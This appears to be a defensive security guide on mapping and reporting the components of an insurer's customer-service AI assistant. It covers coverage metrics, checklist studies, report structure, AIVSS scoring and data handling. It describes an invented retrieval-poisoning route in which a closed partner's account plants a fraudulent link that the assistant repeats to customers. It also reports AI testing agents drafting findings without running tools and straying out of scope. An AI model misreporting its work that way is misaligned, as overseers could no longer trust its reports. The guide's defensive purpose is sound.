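In the insurer's checklist, a verified finding counts as observed directly. In a version-based finding, the assessor observes the version number but only infers the flaw, because the operations team may have fixed it by hand without changing the number. Both of the weaker tiers would therefore be marked "inferred" in the basis field, so the entry should also name the scanner's tier.

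Suppose the scanner reports three flaws in the insurer's inference server: one verified, one version-based and one inferred. The assessor can report the verified one to the operations team immediately. The list of installed updates may show within minutes whether the other two are real. A request that verifies a flaw may return a real password, so the rules of engagement should specify whether the assessor may make such requests.

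### What outside scans miss

The insurer runs its inference server in its own data centre, so an outside scan should find nothing. That result helps assess network exposure, but it doesn't reveal the server's version or whether an intruder on the internal network could use it. Padilla also left out MCP servers that run on a user's own computer, since nobody can reach them over the network. They run with that user's permissions, so one on a claims handler's laptop might be able to read customer files. The assessor needs the software list for staff laptops to find these servers.

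Some public services are hard to find. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found were not on the usual port (the numbered channel through which a program accepts connections). About 38% of the MCP services responded only to requests that used the right hostname, so a scan of numerical addresses alone would have missed them.

External scans reveal little about cloud permissions. A storage area closed to the public may still be open to every employee of the insurer's analytics company, and only an export of the permissions would show this. Scans are also poor at identifying who owns a service. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of its data, depending on the method, and even a successful match often identifies only the hosting company.

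The assessor can estimate how many machines nobody has listed by comparing two inventories made in different ways. Suppose the insurer's asset register lists 40 machines and its network records show 35, with 30 on both lists. Together they contain 45 different machines. If the lists were independent, the estimated total would be 40 × 35 / 30, or about 47, which suggests about two machines are on neither list. The real number is probably higher, because a machine that someone forgot to register is also more likely to be on a network that nobody monitors.

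## Whether checklists improve coverage: experiments with testers

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of an AI reconnaissance checklist. The closest evidence comes from studies of code review, penetration tests of ordinary software, and comparisons between people and AI agents. Most of these studies counted security flaws, but reconnaissance also has to establish ordinary facts, such as which model answers customers. The studies can suggest how a checklist affects what people notice, but not how much more complete it would make the insurer's inventory.

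### Code review with and without a checklist

In the closest experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of code containing two planted flaws. The code wrote a user's unencrypted password to an error log and protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group received no security instructions, and another was asked to look for security problems. The other two were asked the same and given a checklist of either 22 items or seven items tailored to the code. Both checklists had items that pointed to the planted flaws.

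| Group | Developers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Request to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Request and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Request and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The request alone made a large difference. Developers who received it, with or without a checklist, made 54% of the possible finds, about 4.5 times the 12% made by the group without instructions. Braz and colleagues describe the developers who received the request as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

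Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement over the request alone, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. For the outdated algorithm, the results are consistent with the seven-item checklist doing anything from lowering detection by 13 percentage points to raising it by 28. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement.

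The task also left little room for a checklist to help, because a developer can read all 160 lines from start to finish. The insurer's assistant is spread across several companies and is too large for anyone to read through. An item such as "Export the list of accounts from the login system" directs the assessor to something they might otherwise not check. It also requires less expertise than judging whether an algorithm is safe. Most of the developers who missed the outdated algorithm despite having a checklist said they lacked the necessary knowledge. A reconnaissance checklist might therefore help more than these did, but that is a guess.

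Earlier research on checklists in software inspection is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one study in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and three studies that found no significant difference between using a checklist and reading without one.

### Systematic and exploratory testing

A larger study, *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), compared systematic and exploratory penetration testing on a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Systematic testers write their test cases in advance, often from a published list, while exploratory testers decide what to try as they go. The systematic testing used 131 test cases, based largely on an OWASP list of security requirements. For the exploratory testing, 62 students on a graduate security course spent three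 hours each looking for flaws.

The study repeated work that Austin and Williams began in 2011 on other medical records systems, and the results were almost opposite.

| Study | Approach | Flaws found | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and Williams, three systems | Systematic | 136 | 0.55 to 0.94, depending on the system |
| Austin and Williams, three systems | Exploratory | 13 | 0 to 0.40, depending on the system |
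| Elder and colleagues, one system | Systematic | 37 | 0.69 |
| Elder and colleagues, one system | Exploratory | 185 | 2.22 |

Some of the reversal probably comes from the amount of exploration, since Elder's students spent 186 hours on one system, while the earlier testers spent 59 hours on three. The students also explored near the end of their course, when they had more experience. Their rate of 2.22 flaws an hour overstates how quickly they found distinct flaws, because different teams could count the same flaw. The researchers removed duplicates and reports they could not reproduce, which reduced the 484 reported flaws to 185, or about one per hour.

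The contents of each list also largely determined what kind of flaw the systematic testers found. In the earlier work, 42% of the systematic test cases concerned logging and auditing, and 99 of the 136 flaws found by systematic testing were logging failures. Without those, systematic testing still leads, but by 37 to 13. In the later study, only 4% of the test cases concerned logging, and they found three such flaws.

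Elder and colleagues also report that systematic testing found flaws in nine of the ten categories on OWASP's list of major web risks, while exploratory testing found flaws in seven. The whole difference comes from one flaw that the researchers assigned to two categories, so it is weak evidence that a list broadens a search.

The evidence is clearer that each approach finds flaws the other misses. Systematic testing found 37 flaws, 11 of which were not found by any other technique in the study, including the automated tools. Exploration found 185 flaws, 157 of which were not found by any other technique.

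### People and AI agents

One experienced tester may see only a small part of a large system. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten professionals up to ten hours each to test a university network of about 8,000 machines. All began with reconnaissance. Together they found 49 distinct flaws, but nobody found more than 13. Most participants found the same two flaws, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

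The researchers also tested ARTEMIS, their own system of cooperating AI agents. Its better version found nine valid flaws and came second overall on a score that rewarded severity and technical difficulty. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw in a tool with a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed. But it broke into an older server that people had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load the page.

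One professional in the study noted a vulnerable server that others later reported, but never returned to it. ARTEMIS immediately sent an agent to follow up each promising lead. A person without that help could use a checklist to keep track of unfinished work, even if the checklist suggested nothing new. The researchers also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them at least once, and detailed hints worked better than the name of the machine alone. A specific checklist item might help similarly, although the researchers already knew the flaws when they wrote the hints.

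A written record doesn't always help. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave AI testing agents notes on what they had already examined. The newer of their two systems broke into all three practice machines with or without the notes. It never repeated an identical task in either case, so there was no forgetting for the notes to prevent. In the older system, keeping notes nearly tripled the reasoning time per step. Each condition had at most five trials, all on fairly short tasks. Notes may be more useful on longer tasks. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a review of 111 studies found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages of an attack.

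The agents in these comparisons become outdated quickly. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025. Kovacs (December 2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Slightly older agents did less well against people in a study by the security companies NetSPI and Synack, which tested 22 agent set-ups on five web applications between May and August 2026. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the best model found 44% of the known issues, against 49% for entry-level human testers. On every application, a person and an agent together found more than either did alone. The companies sell expert testing, so they have an interest in that result. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best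 AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar results from tests by the training platform Hack The Box, where teams with AI help were faster but the best human team solved more challenges.

Agents may be better suited to reconnaissance than these results suggest. In a study described by SC World, agents solved nine of ten web challenges but struggled to prioritize depth over breadth. On a longer target, Lovelace's agents kept listing and testing services, and in two of three runs the final record contained no attempt to break in. That is a failure in a penetration test, but an inventory needs breadth. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, testers with an AI agent covered more machines but also went out of scope more often.

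### Narrowed attention and box-ticking

Critics often object that checklists narrow attention to the listed items and reward people for completing the form. Defenders reply that a short minimum list covers the routine questions and leaves time for free exploration.

The logging results from Austin and Williams support the worry about narrowing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also supports it, arguing that instructions limit the harms an exercise can uncover. The researchers ran 22,500 simulated attacks under 45 sets of instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area of harm or one specific harm than when they named something in between. This might favour a checklist of specific items plus an open question, such as "What else connects to this system?" But the attackers were AI models, and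 the study measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different problems they revealed.

The code review experiment can't show whether checklists narrow attention, because both planted flaws were on the lists. To test that, researchers would have to plant a third flaw that no item mentioned, then see whether developers with a checklist missed it more often than developers without one.

In that experiment, the software warned developers if they left an item unanswered, and both checklists had an item relevant to the logged password. Even so, 41 of the 76 developers with a checklist missed the password. A completed item is therefore weak evidence that someone has looked carefully. The insurer's assessor has to record evidence for each answer, which should make careless ticking harder, but none of these experiments tested that requirement.

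The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery, and it is also mixed. *Surgical checklists* reports that the World Health Organization's 19-item list cut deaths by 47% and complications by 36% in a 2009 study. A much larger study by Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in either after hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists. It compared 109,341 patients before the change with 106,360 after, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The 2009 study also compared patients before and after, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected either result. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, also found that the benefits varied. One possible reason is that some surgical teams use the list properly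 while others only fill it in. Even the favourable result might not carry over to AI assessments, because an operating team repeats much the same procedure many times, whereas an assessor may never see the same AI system twice.

Elder and colleagues provide some support for the argument for a minimum list, since they found that systematic testing and exploration each caught flaws that the other missed. But they did not compare a list followed by exploration with exploration alone for the same number of hours. Time spent on the list leaves less for exploration, and the two studies of medical records systems had different results on which finds more flaws per hour.

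For reconnaissance, the case for a minimum list is stronger because later work depends on the answers even when they reveal no flaw. The insurer needs to know which tools its assistant can call, even if they turn out to be uninteresting. An assessor with five days might reasonably spend three on the list and two on exploration, perhaps working backwards from a possible harm, as Microsoft's red team advises. The assessor should record which part produced each finding, to learn over several assessments whether the list is worth three days.

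### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of applicable checklist items that the assessor has answered with sufficient evidence. Suppose the insurer's checklist has 60 items, of which 54 apply. The assessor answered 38 of these with sufficient evidence, attempted 10 without getting enough, and did not test the other 6. Coverage is 38/54, or about 70%.

If the assessor also counted attempted items, the figure would be 48/54, or 89%. But it would then measure how much work the assessor tried to do rather than how much the insurer now knows, since an item on the vendor's hidden routing could count as attempted after one unanswered email.

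Coverage depends as much on the number of applicable items as on the number answered. Elder and colleagues excluded 44 requirements that did not apply to the medical records system, such as one about mail servers, and their test cases covered 63 of the remaining 87, or 72%. If they had left the 44 in the denominator, the figure would have been 48%. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for security researchers, recommends reporting coverage before effectiveness, "each with its denominator".

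An assessor can also raise coverage without learning anything, by reclassifying untested items as "not applicable". If the insurer's assessor did this with four items, coverage would rise from 70% to 76% (38/50). Someone else can check for this by reading the reason recorded for each exclusion.

Even an honest total can hide a large gap, as this invented breakdown of the same 54 items shows.

| Layer | Applicable items | Answered | Coverage |
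|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| System | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Total | 54 | 38 | 70% |

The insurer would know a lot about its servers but less than half of what it needs to know about tools, permissions and copies of conversations, where most of the components overlooked in recent incidents were. The total also gives every item equal weight, so a question about the context limit counts as much as one about who can read customers' claims.

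*The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020) criticises the manual for combining everything into one security score, which it calls "an empty abstraction". Coverage has a clearer meaning than such a score, but it does not measure security, since an assessor could answer all 54 items and find that the assistant is badly protected.

### Estimating what everyone missed

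Coverage can't include a component that no checklist item mentions. The insurer can estimate how many such components there are by comparing two assessors' separate lists, using the same method as for the asset register and network records.

Suppose the first assessor finds 20 components and the second finds 15, with 12 in common. The second assessor has found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second assessor also found 60% of all the components, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. The general formula for the total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of components on both. Together, the assessors have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 components, so by this estimate they have missed two.

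With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. If the lists had 10 components in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 30 and the assessors would have found 25 of them, leaving five missing instead of two. The assessors should therefore agree on what counts as one component before comparing lists. If one writes "claims tool" and the other writes the name of its program, they may miss the match, and the estimate will be too high. It will also be too high if they divide the work between them, because their lists will have fewer components in common.

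Sharing a checklist has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that one assessor's finding a component doesn't change the other's chance of finding it, so the second list is a fair test of the first. But two people with the same checklist search and overlook the same places.

For example, suppose the assistant actually has 40 components, but the checklist can lead assessors to only 25 of them. The first assessor finds 80% of those 25 and the second finds 60%, but neither finds any of the other 15. On average, their lists will contain 20 and 15 components, with 12 in common. These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is still 25, but the assessors have missed 17 components, not two. They have estimated only how many components the checklist could lead them to, and they couldn't tell from their two lists that there were others.

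In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI agents on their cumulative findings over several runs, because results vary from run to run. More runs may well turn up more components, but runs of the same agent probably miss many of the same ones, so comparing two runs could also make the estimate too low.

It is better to compare people or methods that are likely to miss different things. In the NetSPI and Synack study, human experts and agents tested one application with 26 known types of issue. Each group found 23, and together they found all 26. If the combined figure merges the two sets of findings, they had 20 in common, and the formula gives 23 × 23 / 20, or about 26. This closely matches the known total, but it comes from a single application, and the companies could only count issues they already knew about.

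For the insurer, one assessor could use the checklist while the other, who hasn't seen the checklist, starts from billing records and network traffic. They should keep their lists separate until both have finished. The estimate would still be a minimum, because there may be components that neither method can find, such as a copy of the chat logs that the analytics company has passed to one of its suppliers.

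## What the final reconnaissance report should contain

The final report has to serve people who took no part in the reconnaissance. Testers will use it to plan attacks on the insurer's assistant, technical staff to correct their own records, and managers to decide what to fix or pay for. No published standard for such a report seems to exist, but an assessor can borrow from guidance on related kinds of report.

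### What existing guidance asks for

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) gives each finding a test case, evidence, an impact assessment and a specific remedy. It also suggests four severity levels, from critical (needs immediate attention) to low (worth tracking). This format suits a successful attack better than an inventory fact. For example, if the assessor finds that the insurer keeps its policy passages in a rented cloud account, there may be no impact or remedy to report.

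OWASP's newer *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* advises companies on choosing testers. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, buyers should expect reproducible results, human checks of high-severity findings, and an explanation of what each technical failure means for the business. Warning signs include claims of complete coverage and scores that the vendor can't explain. The German testing company usd objects in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) that the criteria neglect the websites, interfaces and permissions around the AI. The company sells that broader kind of test, but the incidents at Salesloft and Fireworks support its objection.

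The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides reporting between the testers and the managers of the AI system. The testers write a results report with the dates, preconditions, routes and scenarios, and their reasons for counting an attack as successful. The managers check it for factual errors, then write a final report on the consequences for the business. This division would suit the insurer, because the assessor can establish what the claims tool returns but the insurer is better placed to judge what a leak would cost. The institute also supplies a sample spreadsheet of scenarios and results and sample slides for both reports, all in Japanese.

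The closest match to a reconnaissance report comes from TIBER-EU, a European framework in which testers imitate real attackers against banks and other important financial firms. Before the attack, an intelligence provider writes a report for the testers. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) requires this report to include the scope, the period of the research, outside technology suppliers, what an attacker could find out (such as vulnerable software and leaked passwords), and at least three attack scenarios. *Annex III Content of the targeted threat intelligence report* (2025) makes such contents compulsory under EU law for some tests. The ECB leaves the format open, though Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2026) has an example structure for Norway. Since the aim is to plan attacks, the ECB doesn't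 ask for a full inventory or a list of unanswered questions, both of which the insurer needs.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems. It compares 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the location and how the reporter had accessed the model, but most forms asked only for the model's name. The paper's own form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. One complaint from security researchers who tried early versions was that some questions had no "unknown" option, which an assessor will often need too.

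There is little evidence about which contents make a reconnaissance report more useful. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) reports interviews with 15 people from eight organisations who write, review or approve security analysis reports. It argues that a report's quality probably depends more on operational context and feasible actions than on spelling and other formalities. This is professional opinion about a different kind of report. A better test would give two groups of testers different reconnaissance reports on the same system and compare what they find.

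### The parts of the report and their readers

| Part | What it covers for the insurer | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and scope | Who gave permission, for which systems, and the reason for each exclusion | Lawyers, testers |
| Dates and versions | When the assessor gathered the evidence; versions of the checklist, tools and scanner rules | Everyone |
| Methods and access | What the assessor could see of each component, and how | Testers, later assessors |
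| Component inventory | Each model, tool, store, server and account, with its owner | Developers, operations staff |
| Data-flow diagram | Where a customer's question goes and which data joins it | Testers, privacy staff |
| Findings by layer | What the assessor learned, with the evidence | The owner of each component |
| Links between layers | Findings that matter more together than alone | Testers, security managers |
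| Coverage and gaps | The share of items answered in each layer, and every open question | Security managers, later assessors |
| Priorities for testing | What to test first, and why | Testers, whoever sets the budget |
| Urgent issues already escalated | What the assessor reported early, to whom, and what happened next | Senior managers, incident staff |
| Data handling | What sensitive data the assessor holds, where it is and who can read it | Privacy staff, lawyers |

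Senior managers also need a plain-language page at the front. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) calls for a short summary in lay terms that a board of directors could read. For example, the insurer's board would learn more from "The assistant can look up any customer's claim" than from "The MCP server's token has excessive scope."

The scope section should explain any exclusions, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) also requires. If the insurer's report says only that the analytics company's systems were out of scope, readers can't tell whether someone judged them unimportant or the company refused consent.

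Findings can go out of date quickly. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of how small and medium-sized Danish companies demonstrate their software's security, participants described penetration tests as brief snapshots that new vulnerabilities could soon make obsolete. So the first page should state when the assessor gathered evidence, such as November 9 to 20, as well as the publication date. It could also list changes that should prompt a new check, such as a different model or an extra tool.

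The data-flow diagram can follow the eight steps of the burst-pipe question. Each arrow needs a label for the data and the account or token used, and a mark where it crosses a trust boundary. Solid lines could show flows the assessor saw in logs, and dashed lines could show flows that only a developer described. If all the lines look the same, readers will probably assume the assessor checked every connection.

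The coverage section should give the figure for each layer with its denominator, such as 9 of 20 for the system layer. For each open item, the assessor should record what they tried and who might know the answer. For example, the insurer's contract manager can follow up on an entry like "On November 10 we asked the vendor whether it routes requests to other models, and it had not replied by November 20."

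Testing priorities should reflect how long each question takes to settle as well as the severity of the possible problem. A question that could involve every customer's claims and takes an hour to answer may be worth settling first, even if the assessor doubts there is a problem.

The Japan AI Safety Institute advises agreeing in advance on whom to tell about serious vulnerabilities, then reporting each one immediately. The final report then only needs to record when the assessor reported each vulnerability, who received the warning, what they did, and whether anyone has checked the fix.

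The data-handling statement lists any customer records, chat logs or passwords that the assessor collected, and refers to the retention schedule for them. It should also name any AI service that processed them, such as a chatbot the assessor used to summarise the insurer's logs. Help Net Security advises buyers to ask whether a testing vendor passes customer data to outside model providers. The statement can also confirm two closing tasks from the Japan AI Safety Institute: deleting the temporary test accounts and restoring any defences that the owner relaxed for the assessment.

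### A bill of materials for the inventory

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials also covers models and datasets. GLACIS pairs the two in a questionnaire for assessing AI vendors and names CycloneDX, a standard format that can hold both.

A CycloneDX file can list each component's name, version, supplier and hash, and show which components depend on which. Models have their own component type. An entry for an outside service can include its address, whether it requires a login, and what kinds of data it receives. For the insurer, the small retrieval model would be a component with a hash, while the vendor's large model would be a service without a hash, because only the vendor has the file. The format also has fields for the author's confidence in an identification, and for whether a list is complete, incomplete or of unknown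 completeness. An assessor should use both, because a tidy list can look more complete than it is.

The insurer would benefit most after the assessment. Its software could compare two lists, detect that the claims tool has a new hash, and prompt someone to reopen SYS-04. When a flaw in an inference server becomes public, the operations team could search the list instead of scanning the network again.

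But the list may be wrong or incomplete, depending on its source. If it were built from the insurer's code repository, it would show the latest version of the claims tool, although the server was still running the old one. Building it from the running machines would give the right version but could miss the analytics company, since none of its software runs there. Permissions, behaviour and unanswered questions don't fit well in a list of components, so the assessor can put them in the finding records and use the same component identifiers in both places.

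### Confidence and severity

Severity is how much harm a weakness could cause, and confidence is how sure the assessor is that the finding is true. The report should list them in separate fields because a combined score can make findings that need different responses look the same. Suppose the assessor sees signs of a leak of every customer's claims and gives it a severity of 9 out of 10 and a confidence of 20%. An outdated program on an isolated machine gets a severity of 2 and a confidence of 90%. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.8 in both cases, but the insurer should investigate the possible leak this week and can leave the program for the next routine update.

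The report should state the confidence in a finding separately from its basis. The assessor might directly observe the assistant calling a tool once but have little confidence about how often it does so. An inference from several independent signs might deserve more confidence. A rating of high, medium or low, with a sentence to explain it, is usually enough.

Requiring evidence for every finding can catch invented ones. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes an AI testing system that attached raw tool output to its findings. In 89% of findings, the evidence included the full command, its output and an interpretation. An automatic check downgraded six findings to "unconfirmed" because the model had described results without running any tool. An assessor who uses AI to draft the insurer's report should check for the same problem.

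Identifying a component does not show that it is vulnerable. An assessor who learns which inference server the insurer runs still has to show that this version has a flaw, that an attacker could reach it, and that the flaw works with the insurer's settings. Until there is evidence of a weakness, the severity field should say "not assessed". Otherwise, readers could mistake a list of 40 components for a list of 40 problems. Components without known weaknesses still belong in the report, partly because, as the Japan AI Safety Institute points out, exposed details of a system's inner workings can help attackers carry out other attacks, even if the exposure may do no immediate damage.

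### Scoring one weakness in two ways

A published scoring system makes a confirmed weakness easier to compare with others. The most familiar is CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which converts multiple-choice answers into a score from 0 to 10. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists four bands, with Low starting at 0.1, Medium at 4, High at 7 and Critical at 9. The main score is the base score, which *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes as a combination of exploitability and impact.

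OWASP is developing a separate system, AIVSS, for AI agents. Version 0.8 (March 2026) starts with the CVSS base score and adds points for capabilities that could make a flaw more harmful, such as acting without human approval.

Suppose the assessor reads the running code and confirms that the claims system checks the claims tool's token but not the customer's login. Unless something else prevents it, a customer could enter another person's claim number and see that claim. The attack works over the network, requires only an ordinary account, and doesn't depend on special conditions or a mistake by the victim. It exposes highly confidential data but doesn't let anyone change it or stop the service. Under CVSS 4.0, these conditions give a base score of 7.1, which is High.

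AIVSS adds ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The assistant might get 1 for language, because customers' words lead directly to tool calls. It might get 0.5 each for autonomy, use of context, variable behaviour, incomplete logs and memory within a conversation. The other four (powerful tools, changing identities, work with other agents and self-modification) get 0. The total, *F*, is 3.5. If *B* is the CVSS base score, the formula is:

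AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

*T* depends on whether attackers already have a working method, and *M* depends on how well existing safeguards reduce the risk. With their default values of 0.97 and 1, the score is 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.35 × 0.97, or about 8.1.

| Method | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 base score | 7.1 | High |
| AIVSS, weak or no safeguards (*M* = 1) | 8.1 | High |
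| AIVSS, partial safeguards (*M* = 0.83) | 6.7 | Medium |
| AIVSS, strong safeguards (*M* = 0.67) | 5.4 | Medium |

The ten factors raise the score by one point without changing the band, whereas a single judgement about safeguards can lower it to Medium. With strong safeguards, no flaw can score above 6.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. The tools factor also fits this case badly, because the claims tool gets 0 for only being able to read data, even though the problem is that it reads other people's data.

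AIVSS still helps identify what makes a flaw dangerous. OWASP advises that if most of the score comes from the agent's capabilities, the owner should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. Here, most of the score comes from the flaw, so the insurer should make the claims system check the customer's login.

Other scoring methods also give different results for the same AI threats. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated one set of threats with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's general risk rating, which is separate from AIVSS. Six threats were critical under OWASP's method and none were under CVSS. The report should therefore name the scoring system and version and include the answers each score is based on. AIVSS requires CVSS 4.0, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reports that version 3 was still the most widely used in 2025, so a score copied from a scanner may not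 be a valid starting point.

### Three records and a combined finding

These three invented records come from different layers of the insurer's assistant. The evidence numbers refer to files in a restricted folder.

| Field | Model record | System record | Infrastructure record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MOD-09 | SYS-11 | INF-09 |
| Question | Does the large model repeat web links from retrieved passages? | Who can add passages to the document store? | Which repair firms' accounts can log in to the upload site? |
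| Finding | It repeated a link in 12 of 40 replies | Four repair firms' accounts can, and no employee checks the uploads | Four can, including the account of a firm that closed in 2025 |
| Evidence | E-31: request logs | E-14: permissions; E-15: upload history | E-22: login export; E-23: company register |
| Basis | Observed directly | Observed directly | Account: observed directly. Closure: stated in the register |
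| Confidence | High that it happens, medium on how often | High | High |
| Severity | Not assessed | Low | Low |
| Owner | Head of the assistant team | Head of customer information | Head of IT operations |
| Date | November 16, 2026 | November 13, 2026 | November 17, 2026 |

The model record has two confidence ratings because 40 replies are enough to show that the model repeats links but not to measure the rate precisely. The observed rate is 30%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%.

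None of these findings is alarming on its own. A link to a repair guide can help a customer, the insurer chose the repair firms as partners, and the old account can only upload documents. But someone who obtained the closed firm's password could upload a guide with a link to a fraudulent website, and the insurer's assistant might then give that link to customers.

| Field | Combined record |
|---|---|
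| Identifier | LINK-01 |
| Depends on | MOD-09, SYS-11 and INF-09 |
| Possible consequence | A stranger puts a fraudulent link into the assistant's answers |
| Basis | Inferred: the assessor has observed the separate parts but has not tried the whole route |
| Confidence | Medium, because the output filter may remove unfamiliar links |
| Severity | High, provisional |
| Next step | Disable the old account, then test the filter with a harmless, unfamiliar link in a copy of the system |

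A combined finding is usually less certain than its parts. If the assessor were 90% sure of each of the three records and 90% sure that the filter lets the link through, and these judgements were independent, the chance that all four are right would be about 66% (0.9^4). The insurer can also use the "depends on" field to see when to revisit LINK-01, for example after a model change, because a new model may repeat links less often.

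The insurer can break the connection in several places. Disabling the old account takes minutes, but the same problem will arise when the next partner closes. Requiring an employee to approve each upload would give some protection even if someone stole an active firm's password. The report should give both remedies, since the insurer can do the first today but needs staff for the second.

### Proving that a secret leaked without printing it

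Suppose the insurer's former contractor published a settings file containing a key to the vector database. If the assessor printed the key in the report, every copy would leak it again. The assessor can instead record the type of secret, its exact location, the system it opens, and the date of discovery.

To prove which database key it was, the assessor can compute a keyed hash, a short code made from that key and a second key. Only the assessor and one contact at the insurer should have the second key. The contact repeats the calculation with the database key in the insurer's records, and if the codes match, the database keys are almost certainly the same. An ordinary hash is safe enough for a long random key, but not for a short password. There are only a million possible six-digit passwords, so a computer could quickly hash them all and find the match.

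The assessor shouldn't log in with a leaked key to prove that it works unless the rules of engagement allow it. The database provider's records may already show whether the key is active and when someone last used it. The report entry could read: "A working key to the document store was in a public settings file. The assessor reported it on November 13 at 2:20 p.m. The cloud team confirmed the match and cancelled the key at 3:05 p.m." The assessor should crop the secret out of screenshots, because blurring can be reversed and a black box in a document may leave the text underneath.

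Some evidence must not go into a report, even in a restricted folder. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting child sexual abuse material may be illegal, even to report a flaw. If an assessor found such material in chat logs, the report should record only that they followed the legal reporting procedure.

### Restricted and general versions

A full reconnaissance report would save an attacker a great deal of work, and the Japan AI Safety Institute calls for strict security around red teaming reports. One restricted version is enough if only a few security staff will read it. The insurer needs a second version, without the technical details, if others, such as directors or customers, need the conclusions.

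| Content | Restricted version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Names, versions, addresses and accounts | Types of component |
| Diagram | Every connection and the token it uses | The main flows of customer data |
| Findings | Full records with evidence numbers | Consequences, severity, confidence and progress on fixes |
| Gaps | Every open item | Coverage by layer and the most important gaps |
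| Leaked secrets | Type, location and keyed hash | That a secret leaked and whether the owner cancelled it |

Even the general version could help an attacker if it revealed, for example, that nobody checks repair firms' uploads. The insurer should fix that problem before sharing the detail widely. Shortening the restricted report also shouldn't turn an inference, such as LINK-01, into an established fact. Producing both versions from the same records makes such changes easier to spot.

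Outside readers may need their own extracts. The cloud provider, for example, could receive only the findings about the vector database. One participant in *No Silver Bullet* said their company would give a customer its latest penetration test report, while some companies' agreements with auditors restricted the use of audit reports in marketing. The insurer's report describes other companies' systems, so the insurer should check its contracts before sharing those parts.

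In a TIBER-EU test, the firm's defenders must not learn that a test is under way, so the ECB has the intelligence report shared with the firm's own threat intelligence team only after the test. That team can then use it to reduce the information available to attackers. If the insurer plans an unannounced test of its security staff, it should likewise delay giving them the reconnaissance report, although urgent problems still have to reach whoever can fix them.

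## Retaining and deleting the data gathered

After the assessor hands over the report, the evidence behind it is still on laptops, in tool logs and in a restricted folder. Some of it would be more useful to a thief than the report itself, so before the work starts, the insurer and the assessor should agree on who will keep each kind of data, for how long, and how they will delete it.

### Sorting the data and collecting less

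| Kind of data | Sensitivity | Why | How to collect less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Very high | A stranger could log in with them at once | Record the type and location, not the value |
| Customers' personal data | Very high | A leak harms people who took no part in the assessment | Use invented claims and test accounts |
| Final report | High | It gathers the weaknesses and their locations in one document | Give most readers the general version |
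| Scan output | High | It lists addresses and software versions | Scan only machines in scope |
| Architecture diagrams | High | They show which token opens which store | Leave out addresses that no finding needs |
| System instructions | Medium | They may describe filters and business rules | Save only the lines a finding depends on |
| Transcripts | Depends on the contents | They may contain any of the above | Ask only about invented claims |

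A transcript is as sensitive as the most sensitive thing in it. The assistant's reply to a harmless test question about a burst pipe can include a real person's phone number, so the assessor should read transcripts on the day of the test and move any that need more protection to more secure storage.

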